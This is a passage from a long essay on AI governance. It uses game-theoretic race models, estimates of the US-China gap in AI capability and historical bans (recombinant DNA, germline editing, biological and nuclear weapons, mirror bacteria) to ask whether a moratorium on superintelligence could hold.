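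If the objection is right, racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, can show what a state would have to believe for that to be true.

### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

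Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* · *e* to it. But the team had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and in that case the extra risk brings it nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e · n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, complete enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, so does the temptation, and the risk disappears.

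Knowing more about one's competitors can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, complete enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows either's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A leader that can see a rival close behind takes risks to stay in front. This is a problem for proposals to build trust through openness, though Armstrong and colleagues find that when enmity and the importance of capability are both low, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge.

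The model shows why a race might lead careful people to build dangerous machines. But every team in it must race and can choose only how careful to be. Testing the objection requires a model in which the competitors can also stop.

### Racing against a rival that pauses

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give two states a choice between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make it as safe as possible. Five quantities determine what happens:

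- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, if the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- *C* is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable state wins.
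- The safety level, *s*, is the chance that the winner's system stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*. If the winner loses control, both get −*C*. State *i*'s expected payoff against state *j* is therefore

P(i wins) · [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) · [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

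If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds are multiplied by about 4.5. For two equal states, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

The payoffs below are for equal states when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1.

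| Cost of catastrophe, C | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

If *C* is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, although both states would be better off if they both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which critics of a moratorium usually have in mind. If *C* is 5, each state does best by doing what its rival does. If *C* is 10, pausing is always better.

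The general condition for pausing when the rival pauses is

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] · (1 − e^(−B)) · L − 1

and when the rival races it is

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] · (e^B − 1) · L − 1

where *L* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. For equal states *L* is 0.5, and the thresholds in the example are about 1.6 and 8.9. Between them, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Each would like both to pause but has to trust the other to do it.

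Greater uncertainty makes restraint easier. If σ is 0.2, cutting corners improves a state's chances less, and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize has a similar effect. With σ back at 0.1 and *W* at 0.7, the thresholds are 0.8 and 5.9.

Roussel and colleagues stress that, unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they let *C* exceed 1. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the two models put the same three outcomes on different scales. The key quantity in both is a state's loss from a rival's victory divided by its loss from a catastrophe, with both losses measured from the state's own safe win. This ratio is W/(1 + C), which equals Armstrong's enmity.

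In the example, a state should race against a pausing rival only if it thinks the rival's victory would be more than 39 per cent as bad as a catastrophe. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if the rival is racing. Aschenbrenner, who fears a permanent dictatorship, might well put the ratio above both thresholds. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be human extinction, and who cares about future generations, would put it close to zero. So the disagreement over the race is partly the same moral disagreement that divides Bostrom from his critics.

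### What a lead changes

When one state is ahead, it has less reason to race, because it will probably win anyway. The state behind has more reason to cut corners. Four outcomes are possible:

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Trust, both would prefer a mutual pause, but mutual racing is stable too.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- In Preemption, both race.

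The formulas give the following ranges of *C* for a winner-takes-all race with σ = 0.1.

| Capability gap, Δ | Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

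The model gives some support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead helps safety. A leader with a gap of 0.2 will pause on its own once *C* exceeds 1.4, whereas a state that is level with a racing rival needs a *C* of 8.9. But the leader's restraint can tempt the laggard to race, and a lead does not make the laggard careful. Safe Harmony begins at a lower *C* when the gap is larger, which suggests that two states might agree more easily when one is clearly ahead.

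However, nobody can measure these numbers in the real world. Δ combines computing power, research and national wealth on a scale with no natural unit, so there is no way to tell whether a six-month lead corresponds to 0.02 or 0.2.

### Careful development and permanent refusal

In this model, somebody always builds superintelligence, even when both states pause, because the two probabilities of winning always add up to 1. (Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula it only affects who wins.) Mutual pausing is attractive because each of two equal states keeps an even chance of winning safely. The model therefore supports careful development by everyone, which is close to a moratorium that ends when people know how to build the system safely.

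Permanent refusal gives a different result. If one state never builds a superintelligence and its rival races, the rival is certain to win, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the first state races too, the risk is still 15 per cent, because it depends only on the winner's precautions, but the first state might win. Racing is therefore the better reply to a racing rival, however high *C* is. If both states refuse, the world stays as it is. If each values that at 0.5, the same as a mutual pause, mutual refusal is stable once *C* exceeds about 2.3. On these assumptions, the race objection is correct about a state that refuses alone, but an agreement to refuse could still hold.

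Refusing alone could make sense if it made the remaining competitor more careful. Suppose that a state with no rival close behind runs a 10 per cent risk instead of 15. One of two equal states would then do better to refuse whenever *C* exceeded 8.5. Aschenbrenner himself expects a close race to be far more dangerous than one with a clear leader, so he has some reason to accept this.

The race objection gives almost no reason to launch a system that its makers know to be loveless and deadly. Suppose that such a system has a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that the rival is about to launch one just as bad. Launching first gains only a 1 per cent chance of winning instead of losing. If *C* is 1, even a 2 per cent chance that the rival would hold back makes refusing the better choice, provided that life without a superintelligence is no worse than life under the rival. The objection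 is much stronger against the broad position, which opposes systems that are merely suspect, than against the narrow one. It also gives some reason to launch a loveless system that obeys its owners, since that could be useful in a war and unlikely to kill everyone.

### How much depends on the other assumptions

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent risk on surveys of AI researchers, including the one by Grace and colleagues. As with Bostrom's calculation, such forecasts are not estimates of the risk itself, so other figures are worth testing. The thresholds below are again for equal states, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

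| Risk from racing | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | C above 2.9 | C above 5.2 |
| 15% | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 30% | C above 0.6 | C above 21 |
| 50% | Always | C above 73 |

A more dangerous race makes a mutual pause more stable, but it also makes it harder to pause alone, because the model uses a single number for both risk and speed. A state that accepts a 50 per cent risk also moves so fast that a careful rival has almost no chance of winning safely. In reality, some precautions take a lot of time and others take very little. If careful states could keep up, pausing alone would be worthwhile at a much lower *C*.

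The model assumes that pausing removes all risk, which is hard to accept for a technology that nobody knows how to make safe. If a careful winner still ran a 5 per cent risk and nothing else changed, the thresholds would rise from 1.6 to 2.7 against a pausing rival and from 8.9 to 13.8 against a racing one. If caution didn't reduce the risk at all, no value of *C* would justify a pause. Anyone who defends a moratorium on grounds of national interest therefore needs some reason to think that researchers would use the pause to reduce the risk.

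More competitors make restraint harder too. Roussel and colleagues expect this based on earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues, but do not calculate the effect. If a third equal state joined on the same terms, the thresholds would be about 2.5 and 12.2. A third competitor could be another country or a company that its government does not control.

In the model, the states also choose only once, and the race ends when one of them wins. In a longer contest, a state might pause until a little more safety was worth less than getting ahead of its rival, and then race. The loser might also build its own superintelligence later, with fewer precautions, so a careful winner would end the danger only if it could prevent this. The model also treats each state as a single player, but Roussel and colleagues mention that American leaders face a presidential election every four years, which may reward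 decisions that are bad for the country in the long run.

What governments believe about *C* matters more than its true value. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing public statements by researchers, opinion polls, the declaration signed by 28 countries at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and the safety institutes several governments have since set up. This is good evidence that officials have heard of the risk, but it doesn't show that any government puts *C* above 1.6, let alone 8.9. The American government's AI plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. That affiliation matters most for this optimistic reading of the evidence, since the thresholds follow from the model's assumptions no matter who derives them.

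### Other models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simpler model and reach a similar conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which stands for accidents, misuse and war.

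Accelerating while the rival stays cautious therefore gains a country

(0.5 − x) · (A − B)

and costs it *c*. If the gain is larger than the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the cost is larger, mutual caution is stable as well. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 1.6, so the countries can keep to an agreement as long as both believe that *c* is higher than this.

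In RAND's model, a country is always better off accelerating if its rival does, because it will suffer the harm anyway. The same result holds for permanent refusal, because one side's caution doesn't protect it from the other side's machine. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries need both a shared view of the danger and ways to check on each other.

They then let the race last for many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries meanwhile earn ordinary returns from AI. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual caution is stable when

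[(1 − p) / p] · [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < R_b − R_a

where *R_b* is what a cautious country earns each round and *R_a* is what it would earn by accelerating alone. In the example above, let *c* be 1, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, caution has to pay only 0.07 more per round than acceleration. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to pay 0.6 more. But acceleration may well pay better in the meantime, since the country that accelerates has better products to sell, and then repetition makes restraint harder.

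The countries can overcome this if they punish cheating. Suppose they agree to stay cautious, and to both accelerate forever if either breaks the agreement. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, they have many rounds of mutual caution to lose, so the threat can deter cheating if mutual caution is better for them than mutual acceleration. As AGI gets closer, the threat weakens. Rivals should therefore find it easier to sustain an agreement early than at the last minute. This is a problem for Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and pause late, at least if more than one state has to pause.

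Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. According to Roussel and colleagues, it treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer mutual restraint if it could count on the other, because racing makes both a great-power war and a loss of control more likely. Aschenbrenner's essay gives a good reason to believe the claim about war. He expects a strong temptation to disable a rival's computing centres before the rival pulls irreversibly ahead, and writes that the incentives to strike first will be "tremendous". A state that expects superintelligence to make its rival helpless should also expect the rival to try to prevent that.

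*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, reaches a less hopeful conclusion than Katzke and Futerman. In its model, the United States and China can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the one-round game both choose sabotage. Sabotage might slow the race, but it would hardly improve anyone's precautions. It also makes racing less attractive than Roussel and colleagues assume, because a rival may destroy the racing state's lead.

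Roussel and colleagues cite Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) for challenging the assumption that whoever wins the race gains a decisive advantage. In the model, this is an argument for a lower *W*. If *W* were zero, a state would lose nothing when its rival won safely and would have no reason to race at any positive value of *C*. The challenge is important because much of the race objection depends on a forecast about military technology that nobody can test in advance. But a government unsure about *W* may still act as if it were close to 1, because it could lose its independence if it underestimated *W*.

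### How far behind is China?

If the leading state can take extra caution only until its rival catches up, the size of its lead matters a great deal. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of authoritarian rivals.

Estimates of China's lag in months mostly agree. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Those dates imply a gap of about six months. NDTV's *Chinese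 AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for the best Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), down from six to ten for most of 2025.

The lead looks much smaller when measured by test scores. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. In Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence puts the gap at 3 per cent after a DeepSeek release in September, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website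 that users see). Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day.

A small difference in scores can correspond to a gap of many months, especially on a test where both models score near the top. The size of the gap also depends on the test. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 was much worse than the newest American models at cyberattack tasks. Pethokoukis, who has good reason to take a Chinese advance seriously, estimated in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* that Kimi K3 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until the month before.

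By late November the lead seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index that combines many tests. It suggests the gap could widen to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to American chips they rented abroad and finding it harder to train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation).

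A lead of six to nine months is less than half of what Aschenbrenner wanted. It could cover one of the six-month safety delays he thinks might be necessary, but not the waits of several years that Bostrom's formula often gives when the risk starts high.

### Would China overtake a leader that slowed down?

These figures describe a race in which the leader runs at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that people should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. China's progress comes partly from its own chips, researchers and data, and partly from smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. A slower leader would leave China less to copy.

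80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* illustrates how much copying there may be. The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and so faces less wind. It estimates they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies.

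ChinaTalk considers two ways to slow down. Limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to automate AI research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the public release of finished models would probably keep the lead at its present size, since Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from them. But American companies could still use the unreleased models for their own research, and that already counts as a launch.

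If these estimates are right, Roussel and colleagues exaggerate the boost a laggard gets from racing while the leader pauses. For equal states, halving that boost lowers the thresholds as much as raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 does. But followers that depend on a leader today may not always depend on one. A long American pause would give Chinese companies time to develop their own methods and chips, and they would lose the advantage of starting from behind once they caught up.

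Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could catch up by building more electricity capacity than the United States and stealing American algorithms. Qian replies that abundant electricity is little use without advanced chips, which China lacks. Talent isn't flowing back to China in large numbers either. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Aschenbrenner's worry about theft has held up better, since ChinaTalk thinks espionage is one of the ways Chinese companies keep pace.

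Qian also doubts that a larger lead would make American leaders willing to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be, nobody had a clear answer. Policymakers who want the largest possible lead before slowing down can always find a reason to wait. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar estimate of the gap, saying that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts".

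## Technologies that were banned or held back before

The race objection rests on a more general claim, that nobody can stop a useful technology for long. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which bans can slow but not keep from reaching the valley floor. Its main evidence is that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day.

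These coincidences suggest that one inventor who holds back makes little difference. They are poor evidence about bans, because nobody was trying to prevent aluminium or telephones. Barnett and colleagues have better evidence in attempts at suppression that failed. Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery in the early 19th century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. (Their company, Mechanize, works on automating all jobs, and the essay ends with an invitation to apply for one.)

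### Grace's argument that restraint is common

Katja Grace, who ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, takes the opposite view. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or given up over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. In medicine, by her account, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year.

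She also thinks that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If a delay that long can happen when nobody wants one, a deliberate delay should be conceivable.

Grace also argues that people have no underlying economic incentive to build a superintelligence that would probably destroy the world, because it would be worthless to them, though they might build one by mistake.

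The legal scholar Matthijs Maas adds many military examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), among them radiological "death dust" and a proposed bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. He suspects that people underestimate restraint because a weapon that exists is easier to remember than one that was never built. That is plausible, but his list and Grace's both mix cases of restraint with technologies that simply failed. Maas includes the early electric car, for instance, which he says lost to petrol cars partly because buyers thought petrol more masculine, though poor batteries surely contributed. A long list is therefore limited evidence of restraint, and it is more useful to look closely at a few cases in which people clearly knew what they were giving up.

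### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine other American scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking colleagues throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment with it. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and the second would link the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might spread. The signatories admitted that the risk was only potential and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile experiments. They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the splicing technique.

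The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes two sets of barriers. The physical ones ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. The biological ones included a weakened strain of *E. coli*, of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. No law enforced the rules, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its funding.

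Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium. Paul Berg, who organised it, wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that everyone observed it, but he could vouch only for scientists who worked in the open. The Soviet leadership had by then approved a secret programme to apply molecular genetics to weapons, and nobody outside it could know which experiments it involved. Cobb (2025) points out in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent from the conference and could have added some understanding of that threat.

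Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may agree to prohibit research they aren't sure they can contain. It is good evidence of that, but the scientists gave up little. They could study the danger in small, weakened samples, and it turned out to be slight. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments over the next 30 years with no documented hazard to public health. He also doubts that the same approach would work on later controversies, such as those over embryonic stem cells and genetically modified crops, because economic interests and moral conflicts had become too strong.

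### Editing inherited human genes

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo and any descendants. The campaign against it followed the pattern of Asilomar. *Trust in Science* describes how scientists first talked among themselves, then published a call for a ban, and then held a conference. Katie Hunt's *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (2026) reports that 70 countries now ban it by law.

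The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the taboo on creating gene-edited babies in 2018, when he announced the birth of two girls from embryos he said he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and he received a three-year prison sentence in 2019.

Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, finds this case encouraging. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he estimates that tens of thousands of people could do such work single-handedly, but hardly any do, because they would lose their funding and their colleagues' respect. Bourgon concludes that a ban on superintelligence wouldn't require watching everybody. This counts in favour of taboos, though the world learned about He Jiankui's experiment because he announced it, and someone who wanted an edited child but not fame could have kept quiet.

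The taboo was also easy to keep until recently, because the original editing method could cause large unintended changes and even the loss of a whole chromosome. In two 2026 studies, researchers edited human embryos much more precisely, by changing single letters of DNA. At least two American start-ups, Origin Genomics and Preventive, now hope to make embryo editing safe enough to use. Cathy Tie, who runs Origin, told NPR in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people have the kinds of disease it might prevent. The United States still prohibits the use of edited embryos to make babies. If that prohibition survives once the method works and companies want to sell it, it will be much better evidence for Grace's argument than it is today.

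### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for anyone else. Britain had already proposed a treaty against such weapons. The agreed version, which bans their development, production and stockpiling, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the British draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, and that the American and Soviet negotiators removed both.

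The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed, its leaders approved a huge expansion of their own biological weapons programme. It grew to 40 to 50 facilities, including factories that could have begun making thousands of tonnes of biological agents within a year of an order. Much of the programme belonged to an organisation called Biopreparat, which, according to *Nuclear blindness*, hid weapons work behind nominally civilian biotechnology and drug companies. The weapons work was cheap compared with nuclear weapons, and it was hard to detect because much of it looked like ordinary biology.

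The director of one of the main laboratories defected and told Britain about the programme in October 1989. By July 1991, American and British leaders and officials had raised it with the Soviet government as many as 15 times, and Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying it. In September 1992 a Russian deputy foreign minister told reporters that the violations had continued until that March (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Leitenberg thinks nobody outside Russia knows whether or when the programme ended. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when he wrote.

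The lack of inspections was also a problem for countries that complied. American agencies kept feeding Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret American programme until 1971, well after the real programme had ended. Leitenberg doubts that this affected Soviet decisions, but a Soviet official who believed the reports would have had no inspectors to prove them wrong.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, still consider the convention a success, because 188 states have joined and there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in its first 50 years. The treaty may deserve some credit for this, but states also have reason to avoid such weapons because they are unpredictable and invite retaliation. Preventing attacks would not be enough for superintelligence, because a company that has built one and put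 it to work on research has already launched it, whereas a country can store anthrax for decades without using it.

Inspections help enforce a ban, but they don't guarantee compliance. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the Labour peer Lord Hunt cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, ratified by 98 per cent of countries, as a sign that governments can agree on difficult matters. The convention provides for inspections, yet Syria used the nerve agent sarin in 2017, four years after joining.

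### Nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 under an informal moratorium, which the Soviet Union ended abruptly in September 1961. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect such explosions from a distance, so the treaty required no inspectors on their territory. Underground tests were hard to distinguish from earthquakes, and the treaty left them legal. France and China refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

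A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors monitors for them. The treaty has never formally taken effect because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Even so, only North Korea openly exploded a nuclear device between 1999 and 2024. Other countries could detect nuclear tests, and the countries that stopped testing kept the weapons they had already tested.

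Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament, while the other members renounced such weapons and accepted international inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. These four and the original five are the nine nuclear-armed countries today. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned.

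Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as the true test of whether humanity can control technology, because these weapons have no substitute, and point out that many countries built them. Bourgon says that in the 1950s it was reasonable to expect the weapons to keep spreading until somebody started a nuclear war. Both are right about the history. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limited how many countries got the bomb, but it couldn't have stopped the first country from building one, and many of the countries that didn't get it had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

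A halt to superintelligence would have to bind the leaders before any of them built it. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy while it alone had the bomb. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of studies that apply this history to AI, reports that researchers have concluded from this failure that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty locked in the lead of five countries, and nearly every other country joined. Unfairness seems most damaging when the country left behind is strong enough to catch up, as the Soviet Union was then and China is now in AI.

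### Mirror-image bacteria

The most recent precedent is mirror bacteria, which scientists warned against before anyone had made one. Most of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right glove. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants over much of the world. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless compelling evidence emerged that it was safe.

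Adamala had worked towards mirror cells, so the warning, like the one in 1974, came from people with something to lose. But the signatories didn't have much to lose. Mirror molecules may be useful as drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without mirror bacteria, and the signatories did not object to that. They also thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. No inspectors enforce the call, and it has not yet had to restrain anyone who was close to success. It is valuable as a precedent because scientists proposed to stop before a disaster, on theoretical grounds, since a single release might be irreversible.

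### How superintelligence compares

| | Expected profit | Military value | Visibility of the work | Capable actors | Could one breach be enough for disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Large but distant | Some, in secret | Low | Dozens of laboratories | Scientists feared so, wrongly |
| Germline editing | Modest, now growing | Little | Low | Tens of thousands of people | No |
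| Biological weapons | None | Disputed | Low | Many states | Yes, with a contagious enough agent |
| Nuclear weapons | Little | Very high | High for tests, lower for bomb design | Dozens of states | Only if it led to war |
| Mirror bacteria | Small | Little, since they would threaten everyone | Low | None yet | Possibly |
| Superintelligence | Enormous | Very high | High for large training runs, low for algorithms | A few companies, more later | Yes, if it is loveless and powerful enough |

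Profit is a stronger obstacle to restraint for superintelligence than for any other technology in the table, and military value is tied for the strongest. Maas observes that countries and companies have found it easier to abandon projects that needed years of work with an uncertain reward and nothing to sell in the meantime. AI companies sell each model they build on the way to superintelligence, and those sales fund the next step.

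At least for now, a frontier model needs a great many specialised chips, which are easier to find than a fermenter in a drug factory. But AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear power station is easy to recognise. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expects a halt to need more monitoring than earlier bans, because the equipment used for AI has so many harmless uses. Carlsmith doubts that restraint could last for decades, because restrictions on research on algorithms are hard to verify and so many actors could eventually develop dangerous AI.

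The number of actors matters most when one breach is enough. If each of *n* actors breaks a ban with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

By Maas's count, about a quarter of nuclear programmes led to the arsenals that exist today. If five actors each independently had the same one-in-four chance of building a superintelligence, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76 per cent. Non-proliferation can count as a success even though nine countries have nuclear weapons, but a ban on superintelligence that lacks benevolent motivation would fail if a single one were launched. The comparison is rough, since most of the countries that gave up their nuclear programmes did so for reasons that had little to do with any treaty.

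A moratorium that eventually fails can still be worth having if researchers use the time to make a launch safer. Suppose each of five actors has a 2 per cent chance of breaking it in any year. The first breach would come after about ten years on average, compared with about a year and a half if there were 50 actors. A moratorium would therefore be much more useful while few companies can build frontier systems, and maintaining it would depend largely on keeping that number small.

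None of these precedents shows how such a moratorium should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines a range of arms-control and environmental treaties and finds none that states conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most only set terms for individual members to withdraw. The scientists of 1974 did say what they were waiting for, and they resumed work once they had rules they trusted. A long moratorium that doesn't turn into relinquishment would need both a treaty and stated conditions for ending it.

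### Did anyone give up something they badly wanted?

Barnett and colleagues have an answer to nearly all of Grace's examples. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were available instead, and could ban human cloning because it would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage. They argue that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

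The case studies by AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, partly support them. Geoengineering might save the world $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in damage from global warming, and would cost about a thousandth of that amount. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, saving many thousands of lives. Society gave up a great deal in both cases, but no single company or government could have kept most of the gain. Pfizer wouldn't have earned trillions of dollars from an earlier vaccine and might have destroyed its reputation. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting real temptation, and expects the profits from AI to be easier to capture.

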